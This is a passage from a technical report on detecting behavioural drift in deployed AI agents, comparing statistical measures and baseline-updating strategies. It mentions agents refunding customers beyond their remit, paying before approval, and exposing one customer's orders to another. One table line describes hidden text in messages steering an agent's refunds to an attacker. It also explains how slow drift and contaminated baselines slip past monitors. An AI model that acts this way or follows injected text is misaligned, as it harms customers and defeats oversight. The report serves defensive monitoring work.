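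*Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (Tan, Shih and colleagues, 2025) reduces the computation by splitting the data into batches. It measures the distance from each batch of current data to a batch of training data, does the same for a batch of reference data, and uses a paired t-test to check whether the two distances differ on average. With 100 batches of 100 observations, this takes about a million comparisons, while repeating the full calculation for 100 shuffles would take around ten billion.

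Their experiments also show how badly separate tests can miss a joint change. They simulated 100 features that were independent in the reference data, then gave every pair a correlation of between 0.05 and 0.08. Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests on each feature, a method explained below, missed the change in 91% to 99% of runs, which is about what random 5% false alarms would achieve. A batched Kullback-Leibler divergence missed it in 5% of runs at the weakest correlation and in none at the others. Batched MMD missed 63% at the weakest correlation but only 3% at the two strongest. (The paper gives the changed features a mean of 1, presumably a misprint for 0, since the separate tests would easily have detected such a large shift.)

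The results reversed when Tan and colleagues instead shifted the average of every feature slightly. The separate tests detected every shift, while the batched Kullback-Leibler divergence missed more than 90%. All methods were given the same amount of computation, which was enough for the separate tests to use 87,900 observations but for MMD without batching to use only 100. The comparison therefore shows how well each method detects shifts with a given amount of computation, not which distance is best with the same data.

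### How far values have moved

PSI ignores the order of the bins, so it doesn't measure how far values move. The shop's baseline for refund sizes has ten bins of 80 refunds each. Suppose that in a later period, also with 800 refunds, 40 refunds move out of the fifth bin. PSI is 0.055 whether they move to the sixth bin or the top one. But if refunds average €30 in the fifth bin, €38 in the sixth and €300 in the top one, the shop pays an extra €320 in the first case and €10,800 in the second.

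The Wasserstein distance, also called earth mover's distance, accounts for this. It is the smallest average distance that values must move to turn one distribution into the other. For a single feature, it is

W = ∫ |*F*(*x*) − *G*(*x*)| d*x*

where *F*(*x*) and *G*(*x*) are the shares of values at or below *x* in the two windows. If both windows have the same number of values, the shop can sort each set, pair them in order and average the differences. The result is €0.40 for the move to the sixth bin and €13.50 for the move to the top bin. Because it is in euros, a manager can decide how much is too much without learning any statistics.

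The calculation takes little compute for one feature, but extreme values can dominate it. A single mistaken refund of €80,000 would add about €100 to the result. The shop would also need to resample sessions to find a critical value, because no simple table of them exists. With many features at once, the running time of the standard calculation that Tan and colleagues cite grows with the cube of the number of observations.

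The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test uses the largest gap between the same two curves:

D = max |*F*(*x*) − *G*(*x*)|

The two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov test needs no bins. For large samples, its 5% critical value is about 1.36 × √(1/*n* + 1/*m*), where *n* and *m* are the sample sizes. For session lengths at the business desk, with 500 baseline sessions and 125 in a week, the critical value is 0.136. *You've Changed* (2025) applies the test to features of text to detect whether someone has modified a language model.

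KS uses the order of the values but not the distance between them. In the refund example, D is 0.05 for both moves, so KS is no better than PSI at telling a small increase from a large one. D is also below the critical value of 0.068 for 800 refunds in each window, whereas the PSI of 0.055 exceeds its critical value of 0.042 if the refunds are independent. KS is better at detecting a modest shift across the whole range, such as all sessions becoming somewhat longer, because the small changes add up in the gap between the curves.

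PSI and KS can also be used together on different kinds of data. Żatuchin (2026), in *The Dice Roll Method*, recommends KS for numerical measurements of repeated language-model answers and PSI for counts of the brands they mention. No choice of statistic can correct for measuring the wrong feature. The paper's first version, for example, ran a drift test on a field that turned out to count the word "Research" in each answer.

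#### A comparison under daily monitoring

In *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) compared PSI, KS, MMD and a logistic regression classifier on census data with 14 features. The simulations covered 30 days without drift, followed by a gradual change in recorded ages. With 200 records a day and a final shift of 20 years, KS raised an alert on 90% of the drift days, PSI on 84% and the classifier on 46%. MMD never raised an alert.

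PSI raised many more false alarms when there was little data. At a threshold of 0.2, it raised alerts on 29 of the 30 days without drift when there were 100 records a day, and on an average of 1.6 days when there were 200. KS never averaged more than 0.4 days with false alarms. The PSI figure for 100 records is surprisingly high, because with ten well-filled bins, chance would push a single feature above 0.2 only about 2% of the time, and even 14 such features would produce an alert on only about a quarter of days. Rare categories and empty bins probably caused many of the alarms.

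Singh also writes that using a stricter threshold when testing many features substantially reduced false alarms. But the counts in the paper's tables are identical with and without it, so the software may have used the same threshold in both runs.

MMD's failure here is consistent with its success on correlated features in Tan and colleagues' test, because Singh changed only one of 14 features and the other 13 diluted the difference between the windows. An operator therefore needs to check important features separately as well as use a joint measure.

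### Keeping the result finite when bins are empty

Unlike PSI, the Jensen-Shannon divergence stays finite when the agent gets a new tool, because it compares each window with the average of the two:

JS = ½ Σ *p* × ln(*p*/*r*) + ½ Σ *q* × ln(*q*/*r*), where *r* = (*p* + *q*)/2

In the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a term with a share of zero counts as zero, so there is no constant to choose for empty bins. The divergence can never exceed ln 2, or about 0.69, even if the two windows have no tools in common. In the earlier example, renaming send_reply raised PSI to about 4.9 with a very small constant in the empty bin. The Jensen-Shannon divergence for the same change would be 0.14.

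For small changes, the divergence is about an eighth of PSI, so the business desk's PSI of 0.027 corresponds to a divergence of roughly 0.0034. Its critical value is also an eighth of PSI's. A team that switched measures but kept Lewis's boundary of 0.10 would miss nearly all drift.

Karasan and Hekimoğlu found that the Jensen-Shannon divergence produced slightly fewer false alarms than PSI but was less sensitive in small samples. With 200 observations in each window, it detected a shift of a quarter of a standard deviation 27% of the time, compared with 32% for PSI. With 1,000, both detected it about 97% of the time. With 400, the false-positive rate for Jensen-Shannon was 3.4%, further from the intended 5% than PSI's 4.4%, although Karasan and Hekimoğlu describe its rates as the closest to 5%.

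Sudjianto and Burakov prefer PSI for monitoring because they consider missed drift worse than false alarms. For a tool profile with well-filled bins, the choice between PSI and Jensen-Shannon divergence makes little practical difference. Jensen-Shannon is more convenient for transitions and rare tools, but it is calculated from the same shares as PSI, so it misses the same changes. In the example where the agent pays before approval, the Jensen-Shannon divergence of the tool shares is also zero.

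### Small changes that persist

A weekly comparison doesn't take earlier weeks' results into account. If the refund share rises slightly and stays there, each week's result may be just below the threshold, even though several such weeks together would be strong evidence of a change. Control charts, which factories have long used to monitor production, combine this evidence across weeks.

A cumulative sum (CUSUM) adds up how far each new value exceeds a reference level. At the consumer desk, refunds normally make up 6% of calls, and chance typically moves the daily share by about 0.6 percentage points. The shop wants to detect a rise to 7%, so it sets the reference level halfway between, at 6.5%:

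S(today) = max(0, S(yesterday) + today's share − 6.5)

It starts at zero and raises an alert when the sum exceeds 2.0. Suppose the true share rises to about 7% on day 3.

| Day | Refund share | CUSUM | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.2% | 0 | 6.04% |
| 2 | 5.7% | 0 | 5.97% |
| 3 | 7.1% | 0.6 | 6.20% |
| 4 | 6.8% | 0.9 | 6.32% |
| 5 | 6.4% | 0.8 | 6.33% |
| 6 | 7.3% | 1.6 | 6.53% |
| 7 | 6.8% | 1.9 | 6.58% |
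| 8 | 7.2% | **2.6** | **6.71%** |

The CUSUM raises an alert on day 8, after six days of changed behaviour. No single day would justify an alert, because none reaches 7.8%, which is three standard deviations above normal. The sum was last at zero on day 2, which suggests that the change began on day 3, so the team can check its record of updates around that date. If searches fell to offset the rise, a weekly PSI test of all five tools would have only a slightly better than even chance of detecting the change in any one week.

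The last column of the table shows an exponentially weighted moving average, which is 20% of today's value plus 80% of yesterday's average, so older days gradually lose influence. Averaging reduces the standard deviation due to chance to a third of its daily size, or 0.2 points, so a limit three standard deviations above the baseline is 6.6%. This chart also raises an alert on day 8. It is easier to read than a CUSUM because it estimates the current share, but a CUSUM is better suited to detecting a shift of a size chosen in advance.

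Both methods need very little computation, but each chart covers only one feature. This CUSUM also detects only increases, so the shop would need a second sum to detect decreases. An error in the baseline also accumulates. If the true normal share were 6.6% and the baseline were 6%, this CUSUM would eventually raise an alert even though nothing had changed. Regular differences between weekdays and weekends can cause similar problems, so the shop should compare each day with the normal level for that day of the week.

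#### Adaptive windows

ADWIN (adaptive windowing), which Albert Bifet and Ricard Gavaldà published in 2007, doesn't need a fixed baseline or a fixed window length. It keeps a growing window of recent values between 0 and 1 and tries different ways of splitting it into an older and a newer part. If the averages of the two parts differ by more than

√[½ × (1/*n*₀ + 1/*n*₁) × ln(4*n*/δ)]

it reports a change and drops the older values. Here *n*₀ and *n*₁ are the sizes of the two parts, *n* is their total, and δ sets how cautious the test is.

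The shop could record 1 for each session with a refund and 0 for the others. The new language model raised the share of sessions with a refund at the consumer desk from 24% to 36%. With 10,000 old sessions and a δ of 0.01, ADWIN would need about 560 new sessions, or less than two days of traffic, to detect the rise.

ADWIN has a disadvantage for monitoring agents: once it drops the old values, the new behaviour becomes its baseline. If the team ignores the alert, there may never be another for the same change. Very slow drift may never trigger an alert, because the older part of the window drifts too. An operator who uses ADWIN should therefore also compare the agent with a fixed baseline.

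### Combining everything in one score

A single score for the whole agent is appealing when there are so many measures. *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) proposes the Agent Stability Index for systems in which several agents work together. The index combines twelve dimensions in four weighted categories.

| Category | Weight | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Response consistency | 0.30 | Similarity of answers to equivalent requests; stability of reasoning steps; match between confidence and accuracy |
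| Tool usage | 0.25 | Share of calls per tool; order of calls; argument values |
| Coordination between agents | 0.25 | Rate of agreement; messages needed to hand over a task; how far agents keep to their own tasks |
| Behavioural boundaries | 0.20 | Length of outputs; new types of error; rate of human intervention |

Each dimension has a score from 0 to 1, where 1 means perfectly stable. The index averages the three scores in each category, multiplies each average by the category's weight and adds up the results. The first 20 interactions serve as the baseline. After that, the index covers rolling windows of 50 interactions, and Rath counts an agent as drifting when the index stays below 0.75 for three windows in a row.

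The dimensions are sensible because they include the order of calls and the argument values, which a PSI of tool shares ignores. But averaging can hide a large change in any one of them. The order of calls has a third of the tool category's weight, or about 0.083. If the shop's agent started paying before approval in every session and that score fell from 1 to 0, the index would still be 0.917 with everything else stable. Even if all three tool scores fell to 0, the index would be exactly 0.75, which isn't below the threshold. Whether the team got an alert would then depend on small fluctuations in the other nine dimensions.

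Tan and colleagues classified only 23.1% of simulated cases correctly when they averaged the p-values (the probabilities of such a large difference arising by chance) from four drift tests. Each of the four tests did better alone, and the best reached 57.5%. A small neural network trained on 170 earlier comparisons to combine the p-values reached 71.4%, but few operators have comparisons like these, which came with known answers and contained the same kinds of drift as the test cases.

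The baseline of 20 interactions is also very small. If an agent escalates 30% of its sessions, an estimate from 20 sessions has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. Behaviour that occurs in 14% of sessions has a 5% chance of being missing from the sample. The three-window rule may not help much either. Rath doesn't state how far the window moves each time, but if it moves by one interaction, three consecutive windows share 48 of their 50 interactions and are nearly the same measurement.

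All of Rath's results come from simulation. In 847 simulated workflows, drifting systems completed 50.6% of tasks successfully, compared with 87.3% for stable ones. These numbers follow from the simulation's assumptions and don't show how often real agents drift or whether the index would detect it. The methods section describes only simulated histories, although the limitations section refers to financial services data and observation periods of up to 18 months, which could suggest a field study.

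An operator can still use Rath's list of dimensions as a checklist, but should set a threshold for each dimension and show each result separately. The operator should use a combined score, at most, as a summary for managers.

### Matching measures to changes

The shop doesn't need every measure in this section. It could start with PSI for tool shares and transitions, the Wasserstein distance for refund sizes and a CUSUM for the refund share, then train a classifier once a month to detect changes in combinations of features. Every additional measure adds false alarms, so each one should detect a change that somebody would act on.

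| Change in behaviour | Suitable measure | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The agent uses some tools more and others less | PSI or chi-square on tool shares | Ignores order and combinations |
| The agent uses a new tool or stops using an old one | Alert on the tool's name; Jensen-Shannon divergence | A rare tool barely changes the divergence |
| The agent takes the same steps in a different order | PSI or chi-square on transitions | Many cells to fill; covers only one step back |
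| A longer sequence of steps changes | Counts of longer sequences; recurrent neural network | Needs much more data, or labelled examples |
| Two features no longer go together as before | PSI on combined bins; change in correlation | Combined bins work for only a few features; correlations miss complex relationships |
| Many features change in combination | Classifier between windows; MMD | Costly; can miss a change in one feature |
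| Replies change in subject or wording | MMD or a classifier on embeddings | Doesn't identify what changed |
| Most sessions become slightly longer or shorter | KS test | Ignores how far the values moved |
| Some refunds become much larger | Wasserstein distance | Sensitive to extreme values |
| One rate changes slightly and stays changed | CUSUM or weighted average | One chart per feature; needs an accurate baseline |
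| One rate changes at an unknown time, with no fixed baseline | ADWIN | New behaviour soon counts as normal |

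## How can a baseline be updated while monitoring continues?

Nearly every measure in the last section compares the agent with a baseline. Baselines go out of date because the agent's ordinary work changes as the shop adds products and customers ask for different things. Sources give conflicting advice on what to do about this.

AWS recommends a rolling baseline, which the operator regularly recomputes from recent data, because a baseline frozen at deployment "will eventually flag every day as anomalous". It suggests weekly updates after the first two to four weeks of data collection if developers are still changing the agent, and monthly or less frequent updates if the agent is stable. FutureAGI's *What Is Population Stability Index (PSI)?*, a glossary page from a monitoring vendor, instead recommends a fixed baseline because rolling ones "make the metric meaningless", but neither page reports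 a test of its advice.

Researchers use both fixed and moving reference windows. The survey *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) distinguishes fixed windows, which keep the same sample until someone resets them, from sliding windows, which keep their size and move forward as data arrive. Growing windows keep their starting point and add new data. *No Free Lunch But A Cheaper Supper* (Calikus, Nowaczyk and colleagues, 2019) calls a fixed reference clearly unsuitable for many data streams and includes it mainly for comparison. But *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026), a paper on drift in e-commerce data, uses a moving reference for one dataset and a fixed one for another. Any change in the results must come from the current data if the reference is fixed, but can come from either window if the reference moves.

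### What each kind of baseline misses

The business desk's agent sometimes reads an order that belongs to a different company from the one that wrote in. This can be legitimate, because some firms buy on behalf of others, but it could also disclose one customer's purchases to another. AWS's *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment* suggests tracking such cross-customer retrievals for support agents. Suppose these retrievals start at 2% of calls, or 50 a week, and grow by 10% every week. After 26 weeks, they make up 0.02 × 1.1²⁶, or about 24% of calls, nearly 600 a week.

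The table shows PSI for two bins, these retrievals and all other calls, leaving out chance variation.

| Week | Share of calls | PSI against the week before | PSI against the fixed baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2% | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |
| 7 | 3.9% | 0.0004 | 0.013 |
| 16 | 9.2% | 0.0009 | 0.12 |
| 26 | 23.8% | 0.0027 | 0.60 |

If the shop compared each week with the one before, PSI would never exceed 0.003, and all 26 weekly values would add up to only about 0.024. PSI grows roughly with the square of a change, so the values for many small changes add up to much less than the value for one large change of the same total size.

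A threshold based on the desk's own data doesn't solve this. With the earlier design effect of 6.7, the 5% critical value for comparing two single weeks is about 0.021, and PSI never reaches it. With the fixed four-week baseline, the critical value is about 0.013, and PSI reaches it in week 7. A rolling baseline of the previous four weeks has the same critical value, but PSI doesn't reach it until about week 25. AWS hopes that behavioural baselines will reveal problems like "a slowly rising escalation rate", but a weekly rolling window is poorly suited to detecting them.

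A fixed baseline, by contrast, can keep triggering alerts about a change the team already understands. Suppose the shop starts to sell clothes, which customers return more often, and refunds at the consumer desk rise permanently from 6% to 8% of calls while searches fall to 33%. Weekly PSI is then about 0.007, above the threshold of 0.005 suggested earlier, so the team gets an alert every week.

Later, a fault cuts escalations from 4% to 2% of calls, and the agent reads more orders instead. PSI against the old baseline rises to 0.022, but the alert was already on, so the team may not notice. If the shop had replaced the baseline after the clothes launch, PSI would have risen from about zero to 0.015 and triggered a new alert.

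A fixed baseline is also better for checking repairs. In an example from FutureAGI, a faulty index raised a team's PSI for the sources of retrieved documents to 0.18, and a fix brought it down to 0.06. The repair would have looked like new drift against a rolling baseline that already included data from the faulty period.

### How much normal use changes

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows that ordinary use of an agent can change considerably within months. Anthropic measured the length of turns in its coding agent, Claude Code, where a turn is the time the agent works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. Between late September 2025 and early January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. It fell somewhat after mid-January.

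The median turn stayed between 40 and 55 seconds, and nearly every percentile below the 99th was fairly stable. An operator who froze a baseline in September would therefore have found almost no drift in a ten-bin PSI of turn lengths. But fewer than one turn in 1,000 lasted longer than 25 minutes at first, and an alert set at that length would have fired more often as time passed. A baseline may therefore need updating for one feature and not for another, even when both come from the same logs.

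The change was smooth across new model releases, so Anthropic suggests that more capable models were not the only cause. Users may have come to trust the agent and given it more ambitious tasks, and the product improved.

Experienced users also supervise the agent differently from new users. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it act without approving each step in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people who had reached 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Some of the difference may exist because people who reach 750 sessions were more willing to delegate from the start.

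The mix of users also changes. Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February 2026, and Anthropic thinks the newcomers may partly explain why the longest turns became shorter. A later Anthropic study reports that the share of GitHub projects with active coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025. An operator with one baseline for all users could mistake an influx of beginners for a change in the agent. Comparing users with others of similar experience would help avoid this.

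These figures support AWS's claim that normal behaviour changes, but they come from one company's product, used mostly for programming. They don't show how often a support desk should update its baseline, and they don't justify accepting every change automatically.

### Updating a little at a time

The exponentially weighted average from the last section can also update a baseline:

new baseline = (1 − λ) × old baseline + λ × current

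Here λ is a number between 0 and 1 that determines how quickly the baseline follows new behaviour. If the baseline refund share is 6%, this week's share is 8% and λ is 0.1, the new baseline is 0.9 × 6% + 0.1 × 8%, or 6.2%. The latest week has a weight of 10%, the week before 9%, the one before that 8.1%, and so on. A week's weight halves after ln 0.5 / ln(1 − λ) updates, which is 6.6 weeks when λ is 0.1.

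The table shows results for the growing cross-customer retrievals with different values of λ. The third column gives the number of equally weighted weeks that would produce the same chance error as a long-running baseline.

| λ | Half-life | Equivalent weeks of data | PSI in week 26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (previous week only) | none | 1 | 0.003 |
| 0.4 | 1.4 weeks | 4 | 0.014 |
| 0.1 | 6.6 weeks | 19 | 0.10 |
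| 0.02 | 34 weeks | 99 | 0.34 |
| 0 (fixed) | unlimited | not applicable | 0.60 |

A small λ gives a steadier baseline and reveals more slow drift, but it makes alerts last longer after legitimate changes. Window size involves a similar trade-off. According to *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026), small windows detect sudden changes better but may miss gradual ones, while large windows can be more accurate but may miss rapid changes.

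With any λ above zero, an alert can stop before anyone has dealt with it. After the clothes launch, a λ of 0.1 would bring the consumer desk's PSI from 0.007 to about 0.0055 in the second week and 0.0044 in the third, below the threshold of 0.005. The alert would also have stopped if a faulty update had caused the extra refunds. The shop should therefore pause updating a feature's baseline while that feature has an open alert, and resume only when someone has recorded the cause.

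The program should compare the current week with the old baseline before updating the baseline. Otherwise the current week is part of the baseline it is compared with, which shrinks every difference to 1 − λ times its original size.

The formula works for shares as long as the bins stay the same, but it doesn't work for medians, because the median of two periods combined is generally not a weighted average of their separate medians. For session length, the shop can update the share of sessions in each of many narrow bins and estimate the median from those. Updating with weekly shares gives a quiet holiday week as much influence as a busy one. To give each call the same influence within an update, the shop can apply the formula to counts and then calculate the shares.

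### Keeping a fixed and a rolling baseline together

The shop can compare each week with both a fixed baseline from a period it has reviewed and a rolling baseline from the previous four weeks. Each baseline needs its own threshold.

| Fixed baseline | Rolling baseline | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| No alert | No alert | No change large enough to detect |
| Alert | Alert | A recent change |
| Alert | No alert | An older change that has persisted, or slow drift |
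| No alert | Alert | A return to earlier behaviour, such as after a repair |

The consumer desk's new language model would produce three of these results in turn. When it starts to refund customers instead of escalating their cases, PSI rises to 0.054 against both baselines. After four full weeks, the rolling baseline contains only the new behaviour and its alert stops, but PSI against the fixed baseline stays at 0.054. If the supplier then restores the old model, the fixed baseline's alert stops, and PSI against the rolling baseline rises to 0.054 because the old behaviour now differs from that baseline.

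When only the fixed baseline raises an alert, a chart of its weekly PSI can usually show which of two common causes is responsible. The new model would produce a sudden jump and then a level line, while the growing retrievals would produce a steady climb. After a jump, the team may already know the cause and only have to decide how to respond, but a climb means the problem is still getting worse.

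Two alerts in the same week are not independent evidence of a change, because both comparisons use the same current data. One unusual customer can affect both. The two baselines may also contain the same four weeks just after the shop sets its fixed baseline.

Seasonal work can also trigger an alert against only one of the two baselines. The survey on concept drift calls the return of an old distribution "reoccurring drift". If the fixed baseline includes a month-end and the rolling one doesn't, the usual month-end rush for statements may trigger an alert only against the rolling baseline. The separate profile for statements suggested earlier would avoid this.

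### Replacing the live baseline

The fixed baseline eventually needs replacing. Suppose the shop has reviewed the extra refunds for clothes and accepted them as normal, a decision the next section covers. It can then replace the consumer desk's baseline without interrupting monitoring.

1. Keep the live baseline, version 1, scoring all traffic and sending alerts throughout the process. If the shop switched it off while it built a new one, a fault during those weeks could go unnoticed and also enter the new baseline.

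2. Build a candidate baseline, version 2, from reviewed data. The shop takes four weeks that began after the clothes launch and cleans them as it cleaned the business desk's first baseline. It also stores the versions of the agent and its language model.

3. Set the candidate's thresholds on sessions that are not in the candidate. The shop uses a fifth week for this. It can't copy the thresholds from version 1, because those depended on a different baseline and perhaps on different bins.

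4. Score the same traffic with both versions. For two weeks, version 1 continues to send alerts while the program only records those from version 2. The two weeks contain 5,000 sessions. Version 1 flags 200 of them and version 2 flags 100, with 60 flagged by both.

5. Examine the differences. Version 2 would have missed 140 sessions that version 1 flagged. Reviewers find that 134 are ordinary returns of clothes, but in six the agent paid refunds before the clothes had arrived back. The same fault was present in the candidate's data, so the shop removes those sessions and repeats steps 2 to 4. It also replays old sessions with known faults, such as double refunds, to check that the new version still flags them.

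6. Switch all live scoring to version 2 at one recorded time. If half the servers changed on Monday and the rest on Thursday, an alert could depend on which server handled the session. Each session in progress should finish under the version it started with. The program stores a version number with every score, and that number identifies the bins, windows, thresholds and source data.

7. Keep version 1 ready for rollback. The shop decides beforehand what would justify returning to it, for example if version 2 misses a confirmed fault that version 1 detects. Version 1 can continue to score traffic for a few weeks without sending alerts.

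Agreement between the two versions in step 4 is weak evidence that both are right. If both include the same old fault, neither is likely to flag it, so the shop should also review some sessions that neither flagged.

#### Why old and new scores don't form one series

After the switch, the consumer desk's weekly PSI falls from 0.007 to nearly zero, although only the baseline has changed. On a chart that joined the two series, the drop would look as if the agent had changed its behaviour or the shop had fixed a fault.

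Subtracting a constant from the old scores doesn't help, because the gap between versions depends on what the agent is doing. The table shows PSI for three possible refund shares, with searches making up the difference.

| Current refund share | PSI against version 1 | PSI against version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 0 | 0.007 |
| 8% | 0.007 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.025 | 0.006 |

A fall in refunds from 8% to 6% lowers the old score and raises the new one. To compare weeks before and after the switch, the shop has to calculate both scores for the same period. The two weeks of parallel scoring provide a short overlap. If the shop keeps the original counts, it can easily extend that overlap by calculating PSI for any past week against either baseline.

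If the bins change, a stored count of refunds between €30 and €45 can't be divided accurately at a new edge of €38. The shop should therefore keep the refund amounts, or at least counts in much narrower bins than it uses for PSI. The detectors for single sessions need the original features for the same reason.

### Keeping faults out of the new baseline

Updating a baseline adds recent behaviour to the definition of normal, including any unresolved faults. Calikus and colleagues call one result of this contamination "masking", in which anomalies in the reference data cause similar new ones to go undetected.

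Suppose the shop sets its session threshold so that 2% of held-back sessions exceed it. The shop doesn't know that 3% of the held-back sessions contain the same fault and have the highest scores. The threshold then falls among the faulty sessions, and a third of them raise no alert. If the fault affected 10% of sessions, four-fifths of the faulty ones would raise no alert. The false-positive rate would still look excellent, because every alert would be about a real fault.

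Dropping every flagged session before the update, the obvious remedy, makes the baseline narrower each time. Suppose the shop monitors session length and flags the longest 2%. Each month it drops those sessions, recomputes the baseline from the rest and resets the threshold to flag the longest 2% of what remains. Even if customers and agent behave exactly as before, the second threshold flags 1 − 0.98², or about 4%, of all sessions. The twelfth flags 1 − 0.98¹², or about 22%. At the consumer desk, alerts would rise from 50 a week to nearly 540.

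#### Review

To avoid both errors, someone has to determine which flagged sessions are faulty and remove only those, as with the first baseline. If there are too many to read, the shop can review a random sample and give the legitimate sessions in it more weight. For example, if reviewers read half of the flagged sessions, each legitimate one they find should count twice in the baseline, because it also represents one that nobody read. They should also sample unflagged sessions, since a masked fault would be among those.

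#### Quarantine periods

Some faults are invisible at first. For example, a customer may not dispute a missing refund until the next bank statement arrives. The shop can quarantine new sessions for eight weeks before adding them to the baseline, so that complaints and audits have time to reveal faults.

The delay also makes a rolling baseline better at detecting slow drift. With an eight-week gap before its four-week window, PSI for the growing cross-customer retrievals would reach the critical value in week 7, as early as with a fixed baseline. By week 26 it would be about 0.18, compared with 0.015 without the gap.

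However, alerts about accepted changes last longer, and a gap can make one change look like two. *Detecting sudden and gradual drifts in business processes from execution traces* (2020) tested an earlier method that leaves a gap between its reference and detection windows to find gradual drift. The method tended to report one drift at the start of a gradual change and another at the end. Operators who use a quarantine should check whether a second alert belongs to a change they have already investigated.

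#### Robust estimators

Robust estimators, such as the median and MAD used earlier for session lengths, limit the influence of extreme values. An operator can also cap how far any one update may move a share, so that a single bad week can't change the baseline much. These methods work well against rare, extreme faults but do little against common ones, and the cap only slows the effect of a fault that continues for months.

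Calikus and colleagues propose a way to reduce contamination without excluding every suspicious observation. Their system keeps a limited sample of past observations and gives each new one a weight of e^(−0.96 × *S*), where *S* is its anomaly score. If scores run from 0 to 1, the most anomalous observation has a weight of 0.38 and the most ordinary has a weight of 1. A lower weight makes an observation less likely to enter the sample. The system removes the oldest stored observation that has lower priority than the new one, so the sample still changes over time.

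This requires no human review, but the anomaly scores are computed from the same reference data that the method is supposed to protect. If a fault is already common in that data, new cases of it may get low scores and be added. Calikus and colleagues compared 20 combinations of update strategies and scoring methods on two benchmarks and found that none was best in every case.

### Nautilus Compass

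*Nautilus Compass* (Wang, 2026) describes a working system for coding agents that updates its reference data from user feedback and tests each update before accepting it. Unlike the baselines in this report, the system scores the user's prompts rather than the agent's actions. It compares each prompt with short sentences called anchors, some describing good working habits and others describing known mistakes. If a prompt is closer to the mistakes, the system adds an alert to the agent's context.

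Users can label each alert as correct or false. When someone runs the retraining command, the system multiplies an anchor's weight by 1.1 for each correct alert it triggered and by 0.7 for each false one, keeping the weight between 0.05 and 2. It also adds prompts from false alerts to the good anchors and prompts from correct alerts to the bad anchors.

These multipliers penalise false alarms so heavily that one false alert outweighs three correct ones, and an anchor loses weight unless at least about 79% of its labelled alerts are correct. That may be too strict for rare but serious mistakes, where a team might be willing to investigate four false alarms to find one real case. Labelling errors can also corrupt the baseline, because if a user mistakenly dismisses an alert about a real problem, the system adds the prompt to its examples of good practice.

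Before accepting new anchors, an evaluation gate scores them and the old set on the same test prompts. It accepts the new set if AUROC rises by more than 0.005, rejects it if AUROC falls by more than 0.01, and labels anything in between as marginal. Any operator could use a gate like this in step 5 of the replacement procedure, since it turns "examine the differences" into a test with defined outcomes.

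The gate's weakness is its small test set of 100 synthetic prompts, 50 acceptable and 50 problematic. AUROC compares each acceptable prompt with each problematic one, which gives only 2,500 pairs. A rise of 0.005 equals about 13 pairs, so a better score for one prompt could be enough to pass the gate. Repeated updates against the same 100 prompts would also favour anchors that suit those prompts.

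Wang did this once during development, taking ten of the prompts the system had misclassified, rewriting them as general anchors and adding them to the set. AUROC on the same 100 prompts rose from 0.84 to 0.92, though Wang acknowledges that this figure doesn't estimate performance on new prompts. In the abstract, Wang reports 0.83 on separate prompts from real sessions, but in the section on that test, Wang writes that the results will follow.

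Wang has not yet run a long-term study on real use, and the system is currently used only by its developers and in a small private deployment. The paper therefore gives a clear design for a feedback loop, but no evidence of whether detection improves or worsens after months of updates.

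## When behaviour has drifted, should the baseline be retrained or the agent corrected?

A drift measure shows that behaviour has changed, but not why, or whether the change is an improvement. The PSI can be the same whether the agent has started doing something wrong or is responding correctly to a change in its work. In the first case, the operator should correct the agent and keep the baseline. In the second, the baseline is out of date and should be retrained.

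In a simplified version of the business desk, 20% of the agent's calls are in refund tasks, where a customer asks for money back, and 40% of those calls issue refunds. The agent issues no refunds in other tasks, so refunds make up 8% of all calls (0.20 × 0.40). That share can rise to 12% in two ways.

| | Refund tasks as a share of all calls | Refunds as a share of calls in those tasks | Refunds as a share of all calls |
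|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 20% | 40% | 8% |
| More customers ask for refunds | 30% | 40% | 12% |
| The agent refunds more readily | 20% | 60% | 12% |

With refunds and all other calls as two bins, PSI is 0.018 either way, but the agent has changed only in the last row.

The measurement can also change. Du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of a credit-scoring formula that treats more than two credit enquiries in two months as a sign of risk. If a new lender checks everybody's record for marketing, every applicant gains an enquiry and looks riskier, although none is more likely to default. A stability measure can't distinguish this from a real change in the applicants, so somebody has to investigate.

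### Possible causes

| Cause | Example at the shop | What may need to change |
|---|---|---|
| Different requests | A bad batch of kettles brings in more complaints | The baseline |
| New model version | The supplier's new model refunds customers instead of escalating | The agent or the baseline |
| Edited prompts or tools | A new instruction tells the agent to escalate less | The agent or the baseline |
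| Accumulated memory | The agent saves notes on an unusually generous refund and follows them in later cases | The agent's memory |
| Changed outside service | The carrier stops publishing delivery times, so the agent searches more | The tool that contacts the carrier |
| Altered logging | A software update records every retry as a separate call | The log |
| Compromise | Hidden text in messages directs refunds to an attacker | The agent's access and defences |

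AWS warns that teams choose the wrong remedy when they confuse a change in inputs with a change in how the agent responds to them, or with a drop in output quality. If the shop reacted to the faulty kettles by telling its agent to refund less, the agent would start refusing valid claims.

An agent's behaviour can drift because the software around the model has changed, so an operator who checks only the model's version can miss the cause. In spring 2026, users of Claude Code complained for about six weeks that its quality had fallen. Anthropic traced the complaints to three product changes and found that the underlying model had not changed, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). LeadDev reports that Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning on 4 March, introduced a bug on 26 March that made the agent repeatedly discard its earlier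 reasoning, and added an instruction on 16 April that limited responses between tool calls to 25 words.

### Reweighting to the old mix of tasks

The shop can estimate what the refund share would be if customers still made the same mix of requests:

adjusted share = Σ (task's old share of calls) × (current refund rate in that task)

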